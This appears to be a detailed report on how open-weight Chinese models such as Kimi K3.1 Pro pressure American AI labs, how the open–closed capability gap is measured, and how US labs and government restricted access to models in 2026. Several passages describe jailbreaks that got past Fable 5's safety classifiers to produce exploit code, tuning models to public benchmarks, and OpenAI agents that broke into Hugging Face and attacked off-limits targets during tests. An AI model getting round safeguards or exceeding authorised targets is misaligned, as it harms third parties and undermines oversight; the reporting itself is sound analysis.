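Other news is a better explanation. In the same week, security problems hit PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites, and LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to AI models. Lambert and Brand spent about 11 minutes of their podcast on Kimi and the next 20 on cybersecurity. The other news also makes share prices a poor measure of the reaction to the October launch, because a fall in technology shares that week could have had several causes.

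Price probably mattered too. The Associated Press had described K3 in a July headline as "just as good and half the price". K3.1 Pro only matched the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which gave OpenAI's customers less reason to be excited. Franzen noted that it was priced similarly to Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi were cheaper.

### How an open model puts pressure on American labs

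A near-frontier open model hurts closed labs over months, as their customers spend less with them, so one day's trading is a poor measure of the damage. The first step is for other companies to host the model. Huxiu reports that K3 was already available on Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud customers can rent models from many developers. A business that would never send its documents to a start-up in Beijing may be willing to use the same model on an American server.

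Competition between the hosts then pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model. Kimi's price will probably stay somewhat above that cost, because K3's licence requires large hosts to negotiate with Moonshot. Brand observed in *Podcast #21* that licences giving the developer a share of the revenue are becoming more common (Lambert, 2026). Lambert would like to know whether such licences earn the labs any money. If they do, they help an open lab pay for its next model, but they also weaken the price competition that makes open models attractive.

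Customers also have to switch models, which can be very easy for developers. Moonshot's service accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so Willison could reach K3.1 Pro with a command-line tool he already had by giving it Moonshot's address and the model's name. Dubach (2026), in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, ran K3 inside Anthropic's own coding tool. His recorded session cost $7.18, which he estimated was less than the same traffic would have cost at Opus prices, though he warns that this was not a controlled comparison. He still preferred Opus for difficult coding decisions. He concluded that a cheaper model can weaken premium prices without winning every benchmark, as long as users can change models inside software they already know.

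In practice, then, a customer is more likely to move some of its work than all of it. Take a company that runs 100,000 tasks a month on Opus 5.5. At about $5.90 per task, the cost implied by Artificial Analysis's tests, it pays $590,000. Suppose it moves the easier 70% to K3.1 Pro at $2.11 per task:

- The 70,000 tasks on K3.1 Pro cost about $148,000.
- The 30,000 tasks still on Opus cost $177,000.
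- The bill falls to about $325,000, a saving of 45%.

Anthropic loses 70% of its revenue from this customer, who still considers Opus the better model. To win the easier tasks back on price alone, it would have to charge about 64% less for them. The figures are rough, because easy tasks cost less than average on either model, but they show how a lab can have the best model and still lose revenue. It could respond by lowering its prices, selling a cheaper model for routine work, or continuing to improve its best model so that fewer tasks count as easy.

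### Evidence of switching and price cuts

Some American companies had adopted Kimi before K3. Besides Cursor, Fortune named DoorDash, the food-delivery company, which gave it "lower-level work". The same report mentions that a company running an open model itself needs more technical expertise and has to rent the chips. Price comparisons leave out these costs, which can easily cancel the saving for a small user.

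Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's paid interface for developers had handled at the end of March. The comparison slightly overstates Fireworks' relative size, because the dates are nearly five months apart and OpenAI's figure leaves out ChatGPT. A trillion tokens from a cheap model also bring in much less revenue than a trillion from Opus.

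OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one account, allows usage to be compared across labs. Gul reports that within 12 months of releasing its first MiMo model in 2025, Xiaomi, which is better known for phones, accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens on OpenRouter. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and the model was among the top three by the end of the month. OpenRouter's users like to shop around, so these figures are weak evidence of what large companies with annual contracts do. They do show how quickly price-conscious developers will move to a model from a company they had never thought of as an AI lab.

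Gul argues more broadly that Americans should worry less about a single leading Chinese lab and more about the many Chinese labs that compete as fiercely with each other as with foreign ones. Recent pricing supports his argument. Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro a third below K3, even though the new model was better, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi still charged less. Much of the pressure on American prices would therefore remain if Moonshot disappeared.

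OpenAI also cut some of its prices in August 2026, a month after K3 came out, and Anthropic dropped a planned price rise. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that open models influenced these decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other and with Google, and the cost of running a model of a given quality tends to fall as chips and software improve. Without open rivals, a closed lab might still have cut its prices, though probably later or by less.

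### Demand for computing and for the best model

The investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 assumed that cheaper AI would mean fewer chips. Since then, people have mostly responded to cheaper AI by using much more of it, which requires more chips regardless of who owns the model. Moonshot is an example. Its president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum in early 2026 that the company did not have "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had concentrated on efficiency instead, as Fortune reported. Yet it ran short of computing power in July, when it stopped taking new subscribers, and it made K3.1 Pro by using far more computing for post-training.

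This is good news for chip makers and cloud companies, which earn money from open and closed models alike. It helps OpenAI and Anthropic much less, because the market for AI can grow while the profit on each token shrinks.

The closed labs' better defence is that many buyers will pay extra for the best model. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they kept using Fable for their daily work. They say this is because Anthropic had built better products around its model, such as Claude Code, and because developers can raise their scores on public benchmarks by training on tasks that closely resemble the tests. They estimate that Anthropic had added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it made Claude Code generally available in May 2025, even as free alternatives kept improving.

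That is strong evidence that a cheap open model a few months behind does not stop a closed lab from growing. It is weaker evidence about K3 and K3.1 Pro, because the estimate dates from August, when K3 was a month old and many companies were probably still testing it. It also doesn't show how long the premium will last. Paying three times as much makes sense for a hard decision about a company's software, but fewer tasks are hard for K3.1 Pro than were for K3, and buyers will keep checking which tasks still justify the premium.

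By December, American companies were offering more open models of their own. Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Small on 5 November, and on 1 December Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super and Amazon released Ergo, a model with about a trillion parameters. Amazon's release was a surprise because the company had shut its main AI research lab in July. Lambert said in *Podcast #21* that Amazon's chief executive had told investors that customers wanted good open models they could control and were worried about depending on China in the long term. Amazon also rents out its own AI chips, so it profits when customers run almost any model on them, and cheap models help that business.

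These releases came too soon after K3.1 Pro to be a response to it alone, because a model of this size takes months to build. They could take customers from Moonshot, but they don't ease the pressure on the closed labs, whose customers can now switch to American open models too. For now, a buyer who insists on an American open model has to accept one weaker than K3.1 Pro. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Ergo 177 days behind.

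## How the gap between open and closed models is measured

In early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on one index and 11 to 12 points behind on another. Both indexes are based on tests by Artificial Analysis. Much of the argument over whether open models are catching up is about whether to measure the gap in time or in points.

### Points and time

The points gap is the best closed model's score minus the best open-weight model's score on the same date. If the best closed model scores 60 and the best open one 48, the gap is 12 points. The time lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model reaching it. If a closed model first reached 48 on 1 September and an open model did so on 1 December, the lag is three months.

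Steady progress ties the two measures together. Let C(t) be the best closed score at time t, and suppose that it rises by r points a month. An open model with a lag of L months has the score that the best closed model had L months ago, so:

gap = C(t) − C(t − L) = r × L

In the example, open models are 12 points and three months behind, so closed models gain four points a month. If closed models sped up to six points a month and open models stayed three months behind, the gap would grow to 18 points. Commentators could then correctly write either that open models were falling behind, measured in points, or that they were keeping pace, measured in months.

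In practice, the best scores rise in jumps, when labs release better models. A new leading closed model immediately widens the points gap but doesn't change the lag, because the date on which closed models first reached the open model's level stays the same. Between releases, the points gap stays constant while the lag grows by a day each day. A new leading open model reduces both, so the gap is at its smallest when measured on the day of an open release.

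### Where the 93 days come from

Raschka, who writes books and a newsletter about language models, calculated the 93-day figure from the Progress Index v1. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched this index on 27 October to track capability over time on one continuous scale. The firm's better-known Intelligence Index is useful for comparing current models, but its tests change too often to compare models over a long period. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

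On 3 December K3.1 Pro had 337 points on this index, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier, on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days passed after that. Measured to 23 October, when customers could first pay to use the model, the lag is 52 days.

EconoTimes reported that K3.1 Pro had reached the level of an American closed model "within 93 days" and took this as a sign that the gap was narrowing. But anyone could download K3.1 Pro 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out, and the figure rose to 93 because the lag had grown since then.

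The Progress Index puts the gap at 31 points as well as 93 days, which implies that closed models gained about ten points a month. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 points, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier, on 9 June. The best closed score therefore rose by roughly 14 points between 9 June and 1 September, or five a month, and by roughly 31 between 1 September and 3 December. These rates are rough because a closed model may have scored higher than the open model it is matched with, and a point may not represent the same improvement across the scale. If these rates are about right, closed models were improving twice as fast in the autumn as in the summer, and a three-month lag represented twice as many points.

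Dividing the Intelligence Index's 12 points by the same three months gives four points a month, as in the first example. This calculation is rougher, because a closed model that matches K3.1 Pro on one index may be well ahead of it on the other.

### How 3 points became 12

At launch, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The gap reported in December was 11 or 12 points, but most of the increase came from a change to the index and very little from newer American models. On 27 October, four days after the launch, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of the index with version 5. K3.1 Pro's score dropped to 46 and Opus 5.5's stayed at 58, although neither model had changed. Pearl (2026) noted in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* that K3.1 Pro fell from fourth place to ninth.

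Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon the next day with a score of 59, which widened the gap by one point. EconoTimes gave K3.1 Pro 46 to 47 points in December. A gap of 11 to 12 points puts the leaders at 58 or 59, the same as in October, so the December figure probably leaves out Claude Fable 5.2, and the current gap could be larger.

Version 5 is a weighted average of nine tests, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the weights. Multiplying each weight by the difference in scores shows how much of the gap to Opus 5.5 a test accounts for. These are the four tests on which K3.1 Pro loses the most, as far as the published scores allow a comparison:

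| Test | Weight | Private tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | No | 34% | 59% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond (academic questions) | 10% | No | 37% | 68% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | Yes | 28% or less | 46% | at least 2.7 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | Yes | 45% | 61% | 1.6 points |

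The FrontierCode entry is inferred. Artificial Analysis names DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the best open-weight model on that test, with 28%, so K3.1 Pro can't have scored higher. The four tests make up about 11 of the 12 points.

Two of them, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, were new to the index in version 5. Moonshot's own launch table had already shown K3.1 Pro 25 points behind Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Artificial Analysis also dropped GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks on which the two models were nearly level.

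### Tuning and uneven abilities

In the industry, "benchmaxxing" means training a model on published test questions or very similar tasks. Artificial Analysis says that 60% of version 5 now comes from tests with private questions or held-out answers, and Pearl interprets the change as an attempt to curb the practice. If K3.1 Pro did well in October mainly because Moonshot had tuned it to public tests, the 3-point gap did not reflect the real difference in ability.

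There is some evidence for this. K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test with public tasks, but on the private FrontierCode it does no better than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model that scores 14 points lower on the whole index. When Artificial Analysis replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions from the original exam, Opus 5.5's score rose from 61% to 68%, while K3.1 Pro's fell from 52% to 37%. K3.1 Pro may have learned published answers to questions that the refinement removed, or the new selection may contain more of the subjects it is weak in.

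But Kimi models have done well on other private tests. In July Artificial Analysis ranked K3 second, behind Claude Fable 5, on AA-Briefcase, whose tasks are fully private. K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 on AutomationBench-AA. A model that had only memorised public questions would do badly on both.

Pearl quotes a different explanation from the physicist Stephen Hsu, who had been talking to Chinese labs and said they had not made mathematics and science a priority. This fits the table well, because three of its four tests are about science or academic knowledge. Uneven abilities probably explain most of the fall from 55 to 46, with tuning explaining a smaller part.

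Benchmarks can rank models reliably and still mismeasure the gaps between them. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality scale for AI models from thousands of benchmark scores, then removed the benchmarks that other checks had flagged as contaminated. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old order and the new. But the distances between models changed enough to shift his estimate of how fast AI prices fall, which was 0.73 log points a year, by 0.49.

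The points gap also depends on how much reasoning effort each model is set to use. On version 5, Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort, which costs $10.04 per task, and 35 at low effort, which costs $0.98. K3.1 Pro scores 46. A customer who can't afford $10 a task might instead compare K3.1 Pro with GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs the same per token and scores 55.

### Whether the gap is narrowing

Moonshot's last three flagship models all launched 3 points behind the leader, and Artificial Analysis's figures confirm it:

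| Model | Launch in 2026 | Index version | Score | Best closed score | Gap at launch | Gap later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 4.0 | 54 | 57 | 3 | 6 by 30 April |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 4.1 | 57 | 60 | 3 | 14 in October, on version 4.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4.3 | 55 | 58 | 3 | 12 on 27 October, on version 5 |

Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models* described K2.6 as 3 points behind three American models tied at 57. That gap lasted three days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 60 and the gap at 6.

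The three equal gaps are not evidence that nothing changed after April, because the scale itself changed between April and October. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that K3, with 57, was 13 points ahead of K2.6. That puts K2.6 at 44 on version 4.1, ten points below its launch score, although its weights had not changed. K3 later fell from 57 to 44. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, version 4.3 added AutomationBench-AA, on which K3 had ranked first in July, but also upgraded Terminal-Bench to version 4.0, on which K3 scored only 13%.

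Harder tests lower closed models' scores too. GPT-5.5 scored 60 points in April, but K3 ranked above it in July with 57. Artificial Analysis keeps making the index harder so that the best models don't all score near the top of the scale. As a result, launch-day scores can't be used to measure a trend.

The time lag is a better guide, as long as all the scores come from one scale. According to Raschka, the lag on the day the weights came out was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. The strongest evidence for "narrowing" is that the lag has halved since R1. But it has only returned to about the level of Meta's 2024 release, and four selected releases are weak evidence of a trend. Ergo was further behind than any of them, at 175 days.

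In June, Dborin (2026), the founder of a company called Doubleword, drew a line through the lag on the Intelligence Index since 2024 and projected in *Prediction* that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin did not believe the forecast. When he repeated the calculation for 18 separate tests by Artificial Analysis, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months throughout. He noted that much of the models' total improvement had been in coding, so an index that includes a lot of coding can show open models catching up even if they remain just as far behind in most other things.

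Some of the shortest estimates come from counting the days between launches. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that K3 came out 7 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and 49 days after Claude Opus 4.8, but rejects the idea that K3 had caught up. The first two figures aren't lags, because K3 scored below both models. K3 was comparable to Opus 4.8, so 49 days is a fair estimate of the shortest possible lag. Raschka's 95 days start on 23 April, the day GPT-5.5 came out. The choice of comparison model probably explains why some analysts in July put K3 "a matter of weeks" behind, while Zvi Mowshowitz put it at least four months behind.

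### Epoch AI and CAISI

Raschka, Dborin and EconoTimes all use Artificial Analysis's data, so their figures are not independent of one another. Two other organisations have made estimates from their own data.

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks by estimating how hard each one is and how capable each model is. This lets it compare models that didn't all take the same tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed state-of-the-art closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points since January 2026. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points. On this evidence, the gap had widened slightly by May, but both estimates predate K3 and K3.1 Pro.

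The scores behind the average have wide margins of error. In Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind at launch. But the confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range it would be below GPT-5, which was already eight months old, and at the top it would be ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the strongest closed models of the time. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty in the comparison, because an error in the scale tends to move all the models' scores together. Epoch AI has since adopted a method that estimates uncertainty better and allows direct comparisons between models (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

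The longest recent estimate is from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, about eight months behind the leading American models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) used version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index and estimated a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored higher than V4 Pro on that index.

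Part of the difference comes from comparing two different models, but the tests differed too. CAISI used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two, a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and CAISI's own software test, PortBench, were held out, meaning that developers could not have trained on the questions. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* adds that V4 Pro did worse in CAISI's tests than DeepSeek's own report had suggested.

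Results from Artificial Analysis, a private firm, give some reason to doubt that CAISI, part of a government competing with China, chose tests to favor American models. When the firm gave more weight to science and private questions in October, its results moved in the same direction as CAISI's. This makes an eight-month gap more believable for the abilities CAISI tested, but not for office work, where Kimi has done much better.

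CAISI has also tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. CAISI found it to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, but still behind the leading American models and only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in mathematics and cybersecurity.

### Release dates and unreleased models

The measured gap depends on whether a model counts as open when it goes on sale or when its weights can be downloaded, because Moonshot sells its models before it releases the weights. When version 5 of the index came out on 27 October, the gap was 12 points if K3.1 Pro counted as open. It was 26 points if only downloadable models counted, the best of which were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, at 32 points. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights eight days later, which cut the 26-point gap by more than half although no one had trained a better model. The launch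 date is the right one for judging when American companies faced a new competitor, but what anyone could run or modify depends on the download date.

Measurements of the gap also differ in whether they count unreleased closed models. Raschka counts only publicly available ones and points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Pearl notes that Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first when Google had let the firm evaluate the model but had not released it.

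The lag measured by public release dates can differ from the real one if labs wait different lengths of time to release a working model, and nobody outside the labs knows how long each waits. Suppose an open model is three months behind by release dates. If the closed lab had its model working four months before releasing it, and the open lab waited only one month, the labs are six months apart. If both waited equally long, the three-month figure is correct.

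The measured lag also depends on how long closed labs wait before releasing their models. If American companies held each new model back for two months longer, open models would appear up to two months closer, even if they had not improved any faster. This could explain part of the fall from 95 days to 64, because by 2026 some of the strongest American models were available only to selected users.

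## Which American models were restricted, by whom and why

Commentators often treat the restrictions on American models in 2026 as a single policy, but they were several different measures:

- A developer keeps a model unreleased, or offers it only to partners it has vetted.
- A developer sells a model to the public but blocks some of its abilities, or refuses customers from some countries.
- A government orders or asks a developer to limit a release.
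- A government limits sales of advanced chips, which affects what a rival can build and not which American models it can use.

The reasons for the restrictions also differ. A lab or a government may want to stop criminals from misusing a model, stop competitors from copying it, or keep a rival country behind. A filter that refuses to write malware helps prevent misuse but does little against distillation, because competitors can train their own models on ordinary coding answers. A ban on Chinese customers may hinder copying, but it doesn't stop criminals in the United States from misusing the model.

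### Models reserved for vetted users

In April 2026 Anthropic shared a model called Mythos with a limited group of companies and institutions. It warned that the model was too good at finding software security holes for a wider release, as Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). The invitation-only programme, Project Glasswing, lets defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. By early June it had roughly 200 members in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. The members included Google, which builds competing models, so protecting trade secrets is unlikely to have been the main purpose.

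On 9 June Anthropic released the next version in two forms, which it described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The public got Fable 5, which has safeguards on certain topics. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted. Customers without access to Mythos 5 therefore lacked only certain answers, mainly about hacking and biology. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

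OpenAI took a similar approach with separate models for security work. It released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April to professionals who applied and passed its checks, and had released three more by November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026). Daybreak, its programme for these users, has a Red tier for offensive-style work, such as breaking into a client's systems to test them, and a Blue tier for defence.

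### Blocked abilities and blocked countries

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for signs of a dangerous request or answer. When a classifier flags an exchange, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fortune (2026) reported concern that unrestricted access to Mythos-level ability would make it easier to carry out advanced cyberattacks or develop bioweapons.

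Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This creates a safety margin, so a person who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Anthropic accepted that they would frustrate people with legitimate requests.

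A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unblock a whole class of harmful behaviours. It said in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that making any model completely resistant was probably impossible.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several layers of protection for the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI trained the models to refuse prohibited requests, and classifiers check the output as the models generate it. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI can also check an account's other conversations, because a single request from an attacker can look the same as one from a security researcher.

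foxxelabs' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, First Public Mythos Model*, a post on a small technology site, also lists distillation among the topics that Fable 5 passed to Opus 4.8. If that is right, Anthropic was using the same mechanism for a different purpose. Distilling a model does no direct harm to the public, but it can cost the developer its lead.

The labs' bans on use from China are older. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking API requests from there. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies that are more than half owned by Chinese groups, wherever they operate. It argued that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that its models could end up serving the Chinese military. It also said that the companies could distil Claude and compete with American firms.

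Such a ban works only if the developer knows who its customers are. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and other labs of distilling Claude, and if they did, the ban had not kept them out.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government on 12 June, three days after it released Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI models.

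The directive allowed Americans to use both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a few organisations, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access.

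The government cited national security but gave Anthropic no details in writing. Anthropic later said that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same problem to other models and says they could all write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

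If Anthropic's tests were sound, an attacker lost very little when Fable 5 went offline. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and officials may have been less worried about this one bypass than about what it implied. Amazon's researchers had already found a gap in safeguards that Anthropic described as the strongest it had ever applied, and Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. The company mainly objected to the standard, arguing that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything new. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law.

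A ban by nationality is an odd response to a jailbreak, which works just as well for an American. The Commerce Department probably restricted foreigners because export-control law, which governs foreign access, was the quickest tool available. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. A department spokesman said officials had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI" while protecting its security, but the directive did not single out China and applied equally to a British bank and a Chinese lab.

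Access came back in stages:

- On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, all of them in the United States.
- On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick confirmed the change on X, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
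- On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, after 19 days. Many of the American and foreign partners in Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. It called these commitments a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear how many of them the government had demanded.

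### The request to OpenAI

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on vetting advanced models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order directed agencies to set up a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before its release. The framework did not exist yet when OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 later that month.

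Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and its Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. An unnamed source said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

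OpenAI confirmed the request the next day, when it gave selected partners access to GPT-5.6 through its API and its coding tool, Codex. About 20 partners received access, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026).

It isn't clear how much control the government had over the list. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", which would give officials a veto over individual customers. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) takes Altman's remark from a report in The Information.

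OpenAI treated the arrangement as voluntary, unlike the directive to Anthropic. Legally, it was, and the Axios source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. But OpenAI also had a strong reason to agree, because it had just watched the government shut a competitor out of the market. OpenAI said it didn't want the arrangement to become the long-term default, because it kept good tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

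By 8 July the Commerce Department had cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both on general sale a week before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The June restrictions that people blamed or praised during the K3 debate had lasted less than three weeks and had already ended.

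### Restrictions when K3.1 Pro appeared

By autumn, most of the restrictions came from the developers' own programmes. The table shows the main American releases from September to November 2026 and who could use them.

| Date | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | All customers |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Certain US organisations |
| By 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Users, as OpenAI rolled it out |
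| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted cyber defenders first |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected customers in Daybreak Red |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved security and life-science organisations |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Paying ChatGPT users and API customers |

When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, American customers could already buy its closest Anthropic rivals, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Seven weeks earlier, Deutscher (2026) had reported in *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* that Astra's release had begun. The public could therefore already use most of the American models in the launch comparisons, at least outside countries such as China.

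Anthropic still reserved Mythos 5.1 for approved users. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) again describes the two as one model with different levels of safeguards. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, which sells both, says Mythos keeps the full cyber and biology capabilities. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at launch. According to the technology site tbreak, Anthropic was coordinating with the US government on extending access to more partners at home and abroad, so it is hard to call the limit purely the company's choice. The stated purpose was to prevent misuse, but restricting access to US organisations also kept these capabilities from foreign companies and governments, including friendly ones.

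Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three levels of access in early October, about two weeks before K3.1 Pro came out. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through that programme or a similar one for life sciences, and enterprise customers could also use it through the Claude Security product. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same price for it as for Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so Anthropic was evidently not using the approval process to charge more. On 30 November it extended Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector, who use it on a section of Amazon's cloud built for government work (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

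OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber one day after K3.1 Pro's weights came out. OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the top level on its own risk scale. By default, approved customers must connect to GPT-6 Cyber from networks that OpenAI has also approved. Besides keeping the model away from attackers, OpenAI wanted to limit what it attacks, because in July the company's own agents had broken into Hugging Face while working on a task in a test environment. OpenAI trained the model to attack only targets that a researcher has authorised, and tested it by surrounding a hard assignment with easy targets that were off limits. Without special instructions, it attacked one of those easy targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

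OpenAI released the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, together with Sol. Plus, Pro, business and education customers could use both models from the first day, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported that OpenAI made Astra cheaper but also tightened its cyber safeguards, and warned that they might interfere with some vulnerability research and security testing. Security researchers whose work is blocked can apply to Daybreak or use a model that someone else has published.

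## Did restricting American models slow Chinese labs?

After Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, TechCrunch discussed whether restrictions on American models had slowed Chinese labs. Some commentators had already answered in July, after K3, that American secrecy was failing. Their argument comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

- American developers and the US government withheld the strongest American models.
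- Chinese open-weight models drew closer to the American frontier anyway.
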